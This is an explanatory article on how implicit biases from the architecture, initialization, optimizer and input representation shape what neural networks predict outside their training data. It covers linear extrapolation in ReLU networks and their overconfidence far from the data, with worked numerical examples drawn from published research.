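# How implicit biases determine what neural networks do beyond their training data

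## What settles a network's predictions on inputs unlike its training data?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as a label. In supervised training, engineers collect inputs with their correct outputs and choose a loss, a number that grows with the network's errors on those examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss in many small steps, each time computing how the loss responds to each weight and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The source of the examples is called the training distribution, and the inputs it can produce make up its support. If a network learns to predict house prices from homes of 40 to 200 square meters, a house of 600 square meters lies outside the support.

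Engineers usually check a trained network on fresh examples from the same distribution as its training data, called in-distribution examples. This check reveals little about the network's predictions on out-of-distribution inputs, which come from any other source. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) gives an example using the sine function and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial, a sum of powers of x that approximates the sine near zero. Between −π and π, the two differ by less than 0.01, so if the labels are noisy enough, no test on that interval can show which one produced the data. At 3π, however, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

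More data from the same interval would eventually separate these two candidates, but even exact knowledge of the target function on the whole support would leave infinitely many ways to continue it beyond the support. A large enough network can approximate any of these continuations. A trained network still returns a single value at 3π, which the training data alone do not determine.

### Outside the support or outside the hull

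*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines extrapolation as prediction on inputs outside the support of the training distribution. It measures success by the extrapolation error, which is the average loss between the network's output and the true function over a chosen distribution of inputs that all lie outside that support.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define interpolation and extrapolation geometrically. A new input counts as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training set, which consists of every weighted average of the training points, and as extrapolation if it lies outside. By a theorem they cite, when points are spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, a new point has almost no chance of landing in the hull unless the training set has more than about 2^(d/2)/d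 points, which is roughly eleven trillion for d = 100. They found a similar effect of dimension in ImageNet photographs. When they described each photograph by 10 features of a pretrained network, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the million training images, but with 30 features only 1% did.

Image classifiers do very well on test sets that are, by this definition, almost entirely extrapolation. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that position relative to the hull is a poor indicator of how well a model generalizes. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes their geometry, finding that most test points lie inside the hull when a network's last hidden layer is compressed to its few essential dimensions. Even then, hull membership does not seem to be the relevant criterion. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021),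 in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, moved each test image of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, to the nearest point of the training hull. This made every test a case of interpolation, yet a network's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%.

From here on, "extrapolation" has Xu and colleagues' meaning. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes that, under the hull definition, generalizing in high dimensions requires extrapolation even when the test data come from the training distribution. The word then no longer separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. The support definition is exact when the experimenter constructs the data, for instance from numbers or bit strings. But nobody can write down the support of "photographs of dogs", and the definition doesn't measure how far an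 input lies outside it. "Out of distribution" is the wider term because it also covers a new source that produces the same inputs as the old one at different rates.

### Inductive bias and implicit bias

A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one function rather than another when both fit the training data. Tom Mitchell defined bias in 1980 as any basis for choosing between generalizations "other than strict consistency with the instances" (quoted in Gordon and desJardins, 1995). A bias can favor some functions without ruling out others. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes a soft inductive bias, which allows a flexible set of functions but favors the simpler ones among those that fit the data.

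Engineers can write such a preference into the loss, for example as a penalty on large weights. But networks often generalize well without any penalty, as Vardi notes in the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022). The training procedure must therefore supply a preference of its own. This part of the inductive bias, which is not written into the loss, is called the implicit bias.

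Five ingredients can carry a preference:

- the architecture, meaning how the units connect and what each one computes;
- the initialization, the weights from which training starts;
- the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps;
- the input representation, the form in which the network receives its inputs;
- pretraining, any earlier training on other data.

The ingredients that determine a prediction act together in a large network, and it is hard to tell which of them produced a given one. The arithmetic of a model with two weights is short enough to follow one ingredient at a time.

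### A model with two weights

Suppose a model takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Every training input has the form (c, c) and the label 2c. The model fits the training data perfectly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 2, so the exact fits form a line of weight pairs that includes (1, 1), (2, 0) and (2.5, −0.5).

A linear model with two weights starts at (3, 0) and is trained by gradient descent on the single example (1, 1) with label 2, using squared error and a step size of 0.1. The model outputs 3, which is too high by 1. Because both inputs equal 1, both weights have the same gradient, and each drops by 0.2, to (2.8, −0.2). The next step takes them to (2.68, −0.32), and they keep falling together until they sum to 2, at (2.5, −0.5). If they start at (0, 0) instead, they rise together and stop at (1, 1). Training on (c, c) with label 2c, for any other nonzero c, changes the speed but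 not the endpoint as long as training converges, because the two weights still move by the same amount and their difference never changes.

Both models now fit the training distribution perfectly. Each predicts 10 on the input (5, 5), and no additional data of the form (c, c) will distinguish them. But on (1, −1), the model that started at zero predicts 0 and the other predicts 3.

The same thing happens in a linear model of any size. For squared error, the gradient from one example is a multiple of that example's input. Every step is therefore a combination of training inputs, so gradient descent never changes the weights in a direction at right angles to all of them. In the two-weight model that direction is (1, −1). *Direction Matters* (Wu, Braverman and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof that if gradient descent reaches an exact fit, it reaches the one closest to where it began. The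 proof splits the weights into a part that lies along the training inputs and a part at right angles to them. All exact fits share the first part, because the data determine it. They differ only in the second, which gradient descent leaves at its starting value.

When training starts at zero, the exact fit closest to the starting point is also the one with the smallest weights, called the minimum-norm solution. Here the exact fits are (1 + a, 1 − a) for any number a. Their squared length is 2 + 2a², which is smallest at a = 0. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) stresses that the loss contains no regularization term and that the starting point alone produces this effect. The minimum-norm solution is not necessarily the rule that produced the labels. If the labels came from the rule 2x₁, the right answer at (1, −1) would be 2, and both runs would be wrong.

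The starting weights (3, 0) could come from earlier training, which makes this example the simplest picture of pretraining. Suppose the model first trains from zero on inputs (c, 0) with labels 3c, ending at (3, 0). Training on the second dataset then corrects the sum of the weights but leaves their difference at 3. The prediction at (1, −1) equals this difference, so it comes from the first dataset and can't be inferred from the second.

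Large networks usually start from random weights, so running the same code twice can produce different networks. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use the term underspecification for cases where equally accurate models can behave differently on inputs unlike their training data. They compare it to a system with more unknowns than equations.

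### Changing the optimizer, the architecture or the inputs

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) showed in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that when gradient descent converges to an exact fit in linear regression, the solution does not depend on the step size or on whether each step uses all the examples or a random few. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, does not change the solution either if the weights start at zero. However, Wu and colleagues found that, with moderately large steps that later shrink, stopping early produces different models for full gradient descent and its random-sample version, because the two approach the same solution from different directions.

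Optimizers other than gradient descent can reach different weights from the same training data. One training example that Gunasekar and colleagues use is the input (1, 2) with label 1. Starting from weights of (0, 0), gradient descent moves the second weight twice as fast as the first and stops at (0.2, 0.4). Sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient and so moves both weights equally, stops at (1/3, 1/3) if its steps are small enough. On the input (2, −1), the first model predicts 0 and the second predicts 1/3.

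Sign descent matters because Adam, a standard optimizer for large networks, reduces to it without its memory of past gradients. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared gradient descent with both methods on a small ReLU network, whose units output max(0, z) for input z. The positive class formed two clusters on the right of a plane, one high and one low, and the negative class formed a single cluster on the left at middle height. They proved that gradient descent learns a straight vertical boundary, which uses only the horizontal coordinate x₁, while sign descent learns a bent boundary that also uses the vertical coordinate x₂. In an idealized form of their result, the first rule is the sign of x₁ and the second is the sign of 3x₁ + |x₂|. At (−1, 5), well above the negative cluster, the first rule predicts the negative class and the second predicts the positive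 class.

The proof covers a simplified loss and unlimited data, but in their experiments Adam and gradient descent also differed without those assumptions. In that case, in-distribution accuracy differed too. Optimizers can also select different functions when their test losses are statistically indistinguishable, as *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) describes for financial time series. Pascanu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, conclude that engineers should choose an optimizer for the solutions it favors as well as for its speed, much as they choose architectures.

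An architecture can change the preferred solution without changing what the model can compute. In a diagonal linear network, each input coordinate passes through its own chain of weights, which multiply together, so the output is still a linear function of the input. But in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020) proved that gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, on a class of linear networks that includes diagonal ones, minimizes a quantity between the ordinary length of the weight vector and the sum of its absolute values. When that quantity is the sum of absolute values, the preferred fit to the example (1, 2) with label 1 is (0, 0.5), which predicts −0.5 on (2, −1), the third different answer there from the same single example.

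The input representation can also change which inputs count as new. In the sine example, 3π is outside the training data for a network that receives x. If the network instead receives the pair (sin x, cos x), every x maps to a point on the same circle, and 3π becomes the same input as π, which the training data covers. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* describes this as turning extrapolation into interpolation. It works because whoever chose the representation already knew that the target repeats.

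### The neural tangent kernel

The argument about directions needs a model that is linear in its weights, which ordinary networks are not. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, found a limit in which networks behave as if they were linear in their weights. A training step that corrects the output at one input can also shift the output at other inputs. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how strongly two inputs are coupled in this way, and so serves as a measure of their similarity. It is calculated by multiplying the two outputs' sensitivities to each weight and adding up the products. In the two-weight model the kernel is x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′, which is zero between (1, −1) and any (c, c), so training never moved the prediction at (1, −1) from its initial value. In an ordinary network the kernel changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the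 layers grow infinitely wide, the kernel converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights, and that it stays constant during training. Training with squared error then amounts to kernel regression, a classical method that predicts from similarity to the training examples. The minimum-norm result also applies again. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) proves that, for a network in its linear approximation around the starting weights, gradient descent with small enough steps ends at the zero-loss weights closest to the start.

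The linear approximation holds for very wide networks with a particular scaling of the random initial weights and very small training steps. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that scale matters more than width. If almost any model's output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large factor, the weights barely need to move to fit the data, so the approximation stays accurate. A two-layer network with m units approaches this "lazy" regime as m grows if it divides the sum of its units by √m. If it divides by m instead, the units keep moving and pick up features of the data. Networks that perform well seem to need that movement. On CIFAR-10, Chizat and colleagues measured 91.0% test accuracy for a wide ResNet, a common image network, and 56.7% for its linearized version. For VGG-11, another design, the figures were 89.7% and 61.7%. Part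 of the gap came from optimization, since the linearized models did not fit even their training data, but the ordinary networks were clearly not behaving like their linear approximations. Xu and colleagues proved that ReLU networks continue in straight lines far from the data, but only within the NTK regime, so for a network of ordinary size and scaling their result is a prediction that has to be tested by experiment.

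## How do ReLU networks continue a function beyond the training range?

The theorem of Xu and colleagues concerns very wide networks, but part of its conclusion follows from the architecture alone. As the input moves outward along any ray, the output of a ReLU network with finitely many units eventually follows a straight line, regardless of the network's depth or training. Training affects where the last bend comes and how steep the final line is.

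### Why the last piece is straight

A unit in the first layer of a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant called its bias, z = w·x + b. The unit is on and outputs z where z is positive, and is off and outputs 0 where z is negative. The boundary between these two regions, where z = 0, is a point if the network has one input, a line if it has two, and a flat surface in higher dimensions. Between boundaries, each unit outputs either 0 or a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so the units' outputs add up to a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant too. With a single input, the graph of this total is made of straight segments with a kink at each boundary.

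If every unit in a deeper network keeps a fixed on/off state, the outputs of the first layer are linear functions of the input (up to a constant), so the sums in the second layer are linear too, and so on up to the output. The inputs that produce a given on/off pattern satisfy a list of linear inequalities, one per unit, so they form a convex region, which a straight line can pass through at most once. Since n units have at most 2ⁿ on/off patterns, any ray breaks into finitely many segments, and the last segment continues forever because the ray is infinitely long.

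With one hidden layer, the slope of that last segment has a simple formula. At distance t along a direction v, unit k computes t(w_k·v) + b_k. Once t is large, only the sign of w_k·v determines whether the unit is on. If a_k is the unit's output weight, the final slope is the sum of a_k·max(0, w_k·v) over all units. The biases affect where the kinks lie but not the final slope.

### Matching the square at four points

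The function f(x) = ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2) is a network with three hidden units. Its slope is 0 below x = 0, 1 between 0 and 1, 3 between 1 and 2, and 5 above 2. It equals x² at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| x | f(x) | x² |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 16 |
| 10 | 44 | 100 |
| 100 | 494 | 10,000 |

Between 0 and 3, f stays within 0.25 of x². Beyond x = 2, f equals 5x − 6, so the difference x² − f(x) is (x − 2)(x − 3), which is 56 at x = 10 and keeps growing.

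More units and more data improve the fit inside the range. Halving the spacing between kinks cuts the largest error to a quarter. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted x² between −3 and 3 with networks of twelve hidden units, each adding at most one kink. Going from 5 training points to 150 cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of kinks used rose only from 10 to 12. Most of the gain came from placing the kinks better. None of this affects the outermost segment, which continues indefinitely whatever the target does.

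But the architecture alone does not determine the prediction of 44 at x = 10. Adding a fourth unit, c·ReLU(x − 3), changes nothing up to x = 3 and moves the prediction at x = 10 to 44 + 7c, which is exactly right when c = 8. With enough further units, the network could follow the square out to x = 1,000 before continuing in a straight line. All of these networks fit the four points and are consistent with the finite-regions argument. Rocha and colleagues distinguish what the architecture can represent from what gradient descent converges to, and only the second can determine a single value of c.

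### Theorem 1: what training adds

Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues applies to a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss in the NTK regime, at infinite width and with infinitesimal steps. Let f be the network's output, v any direction, and t the distance from the origin along v. As t grows, the change in output over a further step of length h, f((t + h)v) − f(tv), approaches β(v)·h, where the slope β(v) is a constant that depends on the training data and on v. The average slope over the step differs from β(v) by O(1/t), so the bound on the error is ten times smaller at ten times the distance.

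The finite-regions argument fails at infinite width because random initialization puts some boundary beyond any given distance, so there is no last boundary. The proof instead writes the minimum-norm solution as a combination of the infinitely many features that the NTK of a two-layer ReLU network uses to compare inputs. Each possible weight vector w gives two kinds of feature, the input x itself and the weighted sum w·x, both set to zero where a unit with those weights would be off. To include biases, the proof appends a 1 to every input, so the point at distance t in direction v becomes (tv, 1).

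Whether a unit is on depends only on the direction of (tv, 1), which turns toward (v, 0) as t grows. The remaining angle is arctan(1/t). If weights and biases have the same random spread, the share of units that have yet to switch is this angle divided by π, which is a quarter at t = 1, about 3.2% at t = 10 and 0.32% at t = 100. Units that will not switch again contribute a fixed slope. The share that switch between t and t + h is of order h/(t(t + h)), and each can shift the average slope by an amount of order (t + h)/h. The product is of order 1/t, the rate in the theorem.

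The theorem gives a rate of convergence and a slope that the training data determine. It is less informative about where a given network becomes straight, because the O notation hides a constant that depends on the data and the direction. The slope can also vary with direction, so a network may be straight along every ray without being a linear function overall.

The distance t is measured from the origin, not from the edge of the data, which matters because the network's kinks are densest near the origin. When weights and biases have equal spread, half the kinks of a one-input network start within distance 1 of zero. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) studies a test point near the origin when the training data lie extremely far from it, so the test point is far outside the training support. In the limit, the two-layer NTK solution near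 the origin is quadratic. This does not contradict Theorem 1, which concerns test points that recede from the origin, but the common summary "ReLU networks extrapolate linearly" is only safe for such points.

### How straight trained networks are

Xu and colleagues also trained finite networks with two or four layers of 64 to 512 units, using 20,000 examples per dataset and a range of learning rates and batch sizes. The training inputs came from a cube or a sphere around the origin that reached at most 1 along each axis, and the test inputs reached as far as 2, 5 or 10.

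To measure straightness, they took more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and settings and drew 5,000 random directions for each. Along each direction, they recorded about a hundred predictions, from the edge of the training support to ten times the training range beyond it, and fitted a straight line to them. R² is the share of the variation in the predictions that the line explains, and it equals 1 when the fit is perfect. They report in the main text that R² is always above 0.99, but the more exact figure in the appendix is that more than 96% of the results exceed 0.99.

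R² is a lenient test over such a long span. A line fitted to the true square between x = 1 and x = 11 reaches about 0.96, so a score of 0.99 rules out a continued parabola, but not by much. A high R² also doesn't rule out a sharp bend just past the edge of the data, since a prediction that stays flat for the first tenth of the span and then climbs steadily would score 0.997. The plots are better evidence for the stronger claim that networks straighten almost immediately. In them, the predictions for several curved targets leave the true function close to the edge of the training range and continue in a straight line.

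The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. The square-root failure is perhaps the least obvious, since √x becomes straighter as x grows. But this doesn't help if the network's output already follows the wrong line near the training data. For example, the tangent to √x at x = 1 has slope 0.5 and reaches 5.5 at x = 10, where the true value is 3.16.

The L1 norm, |x₁| + … + |x_d|, is also nonlinear, but it bends only where a coordinate changes sign, so it is linear along every ray from the origin. The networks extrapolated it correctly with suitable settings but failed with others, even on the one-input target |x|. Two units can represent |x| exactly, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the failing network could have represented the target, but training led it to a different function.

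### When a linear target comes out right

Networks extrapolated linear targets well in many settings, but only with the right training data. A network with one input and two hidden units shows why. Let f(x) = a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x), let the target be 3x, and start a and b at zero. Training on the single example x = 1 with label 3 can bring a to 3. The second unit outputs zero at x = 1, so the gradient for b is zero and b stays at zero. The network then predicts 0 at x = −1, where the target is −3, and training on more positive inputs doesn't change that. Adding one negative example, x = −1 with label −3, brings b to −3, and the network then equals 3x everywhere.

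Xu and colleagues generalized this in Lemma 1. Suppose the target is a linear function of d inputs without a constant term, and the training set contains d inputs at right angles to each other, together with their negatives. A two-layer ReLU network trained in the NTK regime then learns the target exactly on every input. It needs twice as many examples as an ordinary linear model because an input and its negative activate opposite halves of the units, and each half has to learn the target separately. When the experimenters solved the kernel regression exactly for 100 random training sets of this kind, the test error was zero to machine precision.

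Theorem 2 replaces the chosen perpendicular pairs with a condition on the training distribution, since real data isn't collected in such pairs. The distribution's support must contain a connected set that meets every direction from the origin, as a cube or a sphere around the origin does. The trained network then converges in probability to the linear target as the number of examples grows. The proof divides the training set into groups of 2d examples. Each group has some chance of lying close to a set that satisfies Lemma 1, and the probability that none does falls exponentially with the number of groups. But each group's chance can be tiny when d is large, because the group has to resemble d perpendicular pairs. Theorem 2 therefore doesn't give a useful estimate of how many examples are needed.

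In practice, 10,000 examples were enough. Xu and colleagues trained networks on linear targets with 1, 2 or 32 inputs, drawing the training data from within 5 or 10 units of the origin along each axis and testing out to 20 or 50. The extrapolation error was small when the training data covered all directions. It was much larger when one coordinate was fixed at 0.1 in the training data, or when some coordinates were only positive or only negative. The house-price data from the earlier example would also fail to cover all directions, because floor areas between 40 and 200 square meters are all positive and so cover only one of the two directions on the line.

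Training data with a fixed coordinate, like the inputs (c, c) used to train the two-weight model, leave out combinations of inputs that the test data may contain. Xu and colleagues connect this with spurious correlations. If camels appear only in deserts in a set of photographs, some combinations of animal and background are missing, and Theorem 2 no longer applies. The link is suggestive, but the theorem is about linear targets, and photographs are far from that setting.

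### Deeper networks

Theorem 1 covers networks with a single hidden layer. In *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) extended the linear extrapolation result to fully connected ReLU networks of any depth, again through the NTK. Their proof is short because their kernel contains no biases. Without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number t multiplies every unit's output by t, and the kernel scales in the same way. The trained network therefore satisfies f(tv) = t·f(v), so a step from tv to (t + h)v adds h·f(v) with no error term.

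This exactness limits what the networks can fit. A function with f(tv) = t·f(v) is a straight line through the origin along the entire ray, inside the training range as well as outside, so it could not match the square at 1, 2 and 3. The theorem therefore extends the result to deeper networks but excludes the ones that made the question interesting, which bend to fit the data and then continue in a straight line.

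Part of the result still holds for networks with biases in the first layer. Such a bias acts as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The output at (tv, 1) is then t times the output at (v, 1/t), and this second output approaches a fixed value as t grows. So the prediction divided by the distance approaches a constant for a network of any depth. This is weaker than Theorem 1, which describes the slope over each separate step and gives a rate of convergence.

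Wu and colleagues trained a four-layer network on the cubic x³ + x² − 10x + 5 and an eleven-layer network on cos(2x). Both networks continued in straight lines beyond the training range. The researchers were mainly interested in networks that multiply units together, for which the corresponding theorem allows polynomial rather than linear growth.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved a related result for infinitely wide fully connected networks of any depth. With ReLU and similar activations, there is always some finite training set for which the prediction, averaged over random initializations, grows without bound. A network can therefore produce outputs of any size even when all its training labels are small, and in a classifier the same growth in the scores can produce extreme confidence. This growth is not necessarily an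 error, since a linear target also grows without bound.

### What fixes the final slope

In small experiments, Ziomek and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two layers of 128 units on a sine, a straight line and a parabola, each from five random initializations. The networks typically continued the data's trend near the edge of the training range. The three-unit example does the same, with a final slope of 5, which lies between the parabola's slopes of 4 at x = 2 and 6 at x = 3.

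If trained networks follow the trend at the edge of their training data, their predictions far from the data depend heavily on where the data stop. A network trained on a sine up to a peak would continue it as a nearly flat line. If the data ended at 2π instead, where the sine rises with slope 1, the line would exceed 13 by x = 20, although the sine never exceeds 1. The two training sets come from the same function and may be equally easy to fit.

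A ReLU network may not continue the trend at the edge of the training data, because some of its kinks can lie beyond that edge. Suppose the training inputs lie between 0 and 3 and the random initialization includes a unit 0.5·ReLU(x − 5). The unit is off on every training input, so the gradients of all its weights are zero and gradient descent never changes it. Like the direction (1, −1) in the two-weight model, it is a part of the starting point that the data cannot affect. If two trained networks are identical except that only one has this unit, they agree everywhere between 0 and 3, but their predictions differ by 2.5 at x = 10 and by 47.5 at x = 100. The difference grows in proportion to the distance past the kink. A penalty on large weights would slowly shrink such a unit.

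The theory of infinitely wide networks contains the same effect. In the formula that Ziomek and colleagues use, the trained network equals the kernel regression on the labels plus a term from the initial network. This term is the network's output before training, minus the kernel regression fitted to that output at the training inputs. It is zero at every training input but generally not elsewhere. Its average over initializations is zero, which is why their theorem concerns the average prediction. Xu and colleagues use the formula without this term, so the slope β(v) in Theorem 1 is that of the average prediction, or of a network whose output starts at zero. The slope of a single network that starts from random weights is β(v) plus a random contribution from its initialization.

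The size of that contribution depends on the scale of the initial weights, and the published plots don't show it well. Ziomek and colleagues plot the mean of five runs with a 95% confidence interval for the mean. This interval narrows as the number of runs increases, even if the runs themselves remain far apart, so it understates how far a single network may deviate from the mean.

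## Are networks overconfident far from their training data?

A ReLU network's outputs grow linearly far from its training data. A classifier converts these outputs into probabilities, so it gives one class a probability near 1. A model is overconfident if the probabilities it assigns to its predictions exceed the share of its predictions that are correct.

### From scores to confidence

A classifier with K classes computes one number per class, called a score or logit. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives K probabilities that add up to 1. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. That probability is its confidence, which can't be lower than 1/K. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so with two classes whose scores differ by a gap g, the confidence is σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)).

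Suppose the gap at distance t from the origin is 0.1t. The confidence is then 0.73 at t = 10, 0.993 at t = 50 and 0.99995 at t = 100. The network can reach these values without any training examples near those distances.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the probability of one class tends to 1 along almost every ray from the origin. Their theorem covers piecewise linear networks of any depth, including those with convolutions, skip connections and pooling. Far enough out, any ray stays in a single linear region, where the score of class k is v_k·x + a_k for some fixed vector v_k and number a_k. If we multiply the input x by a large number α, the gap between the scores of classes k and l becomes α(v_k − v_l)·x + (a_k − a_l). Only the first term changes with α, so the class with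 the largest v_k·x eventually leads every other class by a margin that grows without limit, and its probability tends to 1.

This argument needs a single leading class, so the theorem assumes that no two classes have the same vector in any region. Classes with different vectors can still tie, but only for inputs on a flat surface through the origin, so the result holds for "almost" every input. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating the assumption unless its output is constant. Small networks can violate it, though. The three-unit network that matched x² at four points has every unit off below zero, so a classifier built on those units would give the same scores, and the same confidence, at −10 and at −1,000.

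Dividing all scores by a constant, called the temperature, is a common correction for overconfidence on familiar data, but it does not help here. With a temperature of 10, confidence still reaches 0.993, but at t = 500 instead of t = 50.

The theorem gives no distance at which confidence becomes extreme, so Hein and colleagues measured it. They multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for the hundred-class CIFAR-100, and 28.1 for SVHN (photographed house numbers). The theorem does not strictly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range, so an image cannot be scaled without limit. But when the researchers forced the scaled noise back into that range, each of the four networks was still more than 95% confident on at least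 98.7% of the images.

Radial basis function (RBF) networks behave differently. Each score is a weighted sum of bumps centered on the training points, and the height of a bump falls off as e^(−γr²) with the distance r from its center. Far from all training points, every score is close to zero, so with K classes the confidence approaches 1/K. Hein and colleagues derived a distance beyond which the confidence is guaranteed to be within a given margin of 1/K. With two classes, γ = 1 and bump weights that differ between the classes by 10 in total, the confidence is within 0.05 of one half at every input more than about 2.2 from the nearest training point.

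They regard low confidence far from the data as a minimal requirement for any classifier, which seems too strong. A model trained on homes of 40 to 200 square meters to predict whether a home costs more than some threshold should be more certain about a home of 600 square meters. Rocha and colleagues give a less obvious case, a ripple pattern whose frequency changes with distance from the center. A model that recovered the exact rule could answer 56.3% of the distant queries from the training data alone. Uncertainty estimates based on distance were highest for those queries, while groups of separately trained networks were confidently wrong about them. High confidence far from the data is an error only if the straight-line continuation is wrong there, and distance alone is not enough to determine whether it is.

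### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues proposed two changes to training. The simpler one, CEDA, fills half of each training batch with smoothed noise images and adds a loss term that penalizes high confidence on them. The other, ACET, first changes every pixel of each noise image by up to 0.3 to find the version on which the network is most confident, then penalizes the confidence on that version. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average confidence, which can be no lower than 0.1, was as follows:

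| Test inputs | Standard training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| SVHN | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

Neither method reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10. Both lowered confidence on images of house numbers, which neither had used in training, but made no difference on CIFAR-100, whose images are similar in structure to CIFAR-10's. The networks learned to make less confident predictions on noise and some other unfamiliar inputs, but not on all of them.

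The theorem still applies to networks trained with ACET, because they are ReLU networks. Scaling up noise still brought them to 99.9% confidence, although the median scaling factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 to about 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST. On CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9. Hein and colleagues concluded that only a different architecture could remove the problem.

### Averaging over many weights

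*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) keeps the network's architecture and changes how it makes predictions. A Bayesian classifier has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting, and it averages its predictions over that distribution. The paper mostly uses the Laplace approximation, which needs no retraining. This approximation is a Gaussian centered on the trained weights, wide in directions where changing the weights barely affects the loss and narrow where the data constrain them.

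With two classes, the last layer computes the gap w·φ(x), where φ(x) lists the outputs of the last hidden layer. If only the last-layer weights w are uncertain, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the gap has mean m = μ·φ and variance v = φᵀΣφ. The average of σ over a Gaussian has no simple formula, but σ(m/√(1 + πv/8)) is a standard approximation.

Far along a ray, φ grows in proportion to t. The mean is linear in φ, so it grows as t. The variance is quadratic in φ, so it grows as t², and its square root grows as t. The 1 under the root becomes negligible, t cancels from the fraction, and the confidence tends to a value below 1. If the variance grew only in proportion to t, the fraction would grow as √t and the confidence would still tend to 1.

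If the mean and standard deviation are both 0.1t, the averaged confidence at t = 10 is 0.70, compared with 0.73 for the single trained network. At t = 50 it is 0.82, compared with 0.993. As t grows, the fraction tends to 1/√(π/8), about 1.6, and the confidence to about 0.83. Every individual setting of the weights still becomes certain far away, as the theorem implies. But a Gaussian with equal mean and standard deviation is positive 84% of the time, so 84% of the settings become certain of one class and 16% of the other. The exact limit of the averaged confidence is therefore 0.84, slightly above the approximate value of 0.83.

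A limit below 1 may still be very high. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.02t, the approximation tends to 0.9997. The bound that Kristiadi and colleagues proved depends on the length of μ relative to the smallest spread in any direction, so it is nearly useless when the distribution is narrow. They could widen the distribution by assuming a larger spread of the weights before training, but this also lowers confidence on familiar inputs, so they chose the spread to balance confidence on familiar images against uncertainty on noise.

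The researchers tested the networks on noise multiplied by 100 in four two-class tasks, each built from a pair of easily confused classes. Average confidence on the noise fell from 98.8–100% to 50.6–67.5%. But average confidence also fell on ordinary MNIST test digits, from 99.9% to 79.4%, so the classifier is now underconfident on those digits unless it gets about a fifth of them wrong.

The proofs cover only two classes. With ten classes and noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method lowered a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%, but left an MNIST network's at 99.9%. Using a Gaussian over the weights of all layers lowered the MNIST network's average confidence to 55.6%.

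Averaging doesn't correct any wrong answers in the two-class case, because the approximate formula divides the gap by a positive number, which leaves its sign and therefore the predicted class unchanged. Averaging also does little to separate familiar images from moderately unfamiliar ones. For the CIFAR-10 network, average confidence on SVHN fell from 62.5% to 45.9%, but it also fell on CIFAR-10. The chance that a random CIFAR-10 image receives higher confidence than a random SVHN image rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%.

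The linear growth of the features can also help detect inputs far from the training data. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), which predicts how single cells respond to interventions, uses a theorem proved for an earlier model, NatPN. That model fits a probability density to the features of a ReLU network and treats the density at a new input as the amount of evidence for its prediction. If the density meets mild conditions and the feature map in the outermost region has independent rows, the features go to infinity along almost every ray and the evidence tends to zero. The proof starts from the same lemma about rays as that of Hein and colleagues, but the result differs because NatPN assigns little evidence to the large features that a softmax would convert into certainty.

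### Predictions that move toward a constant

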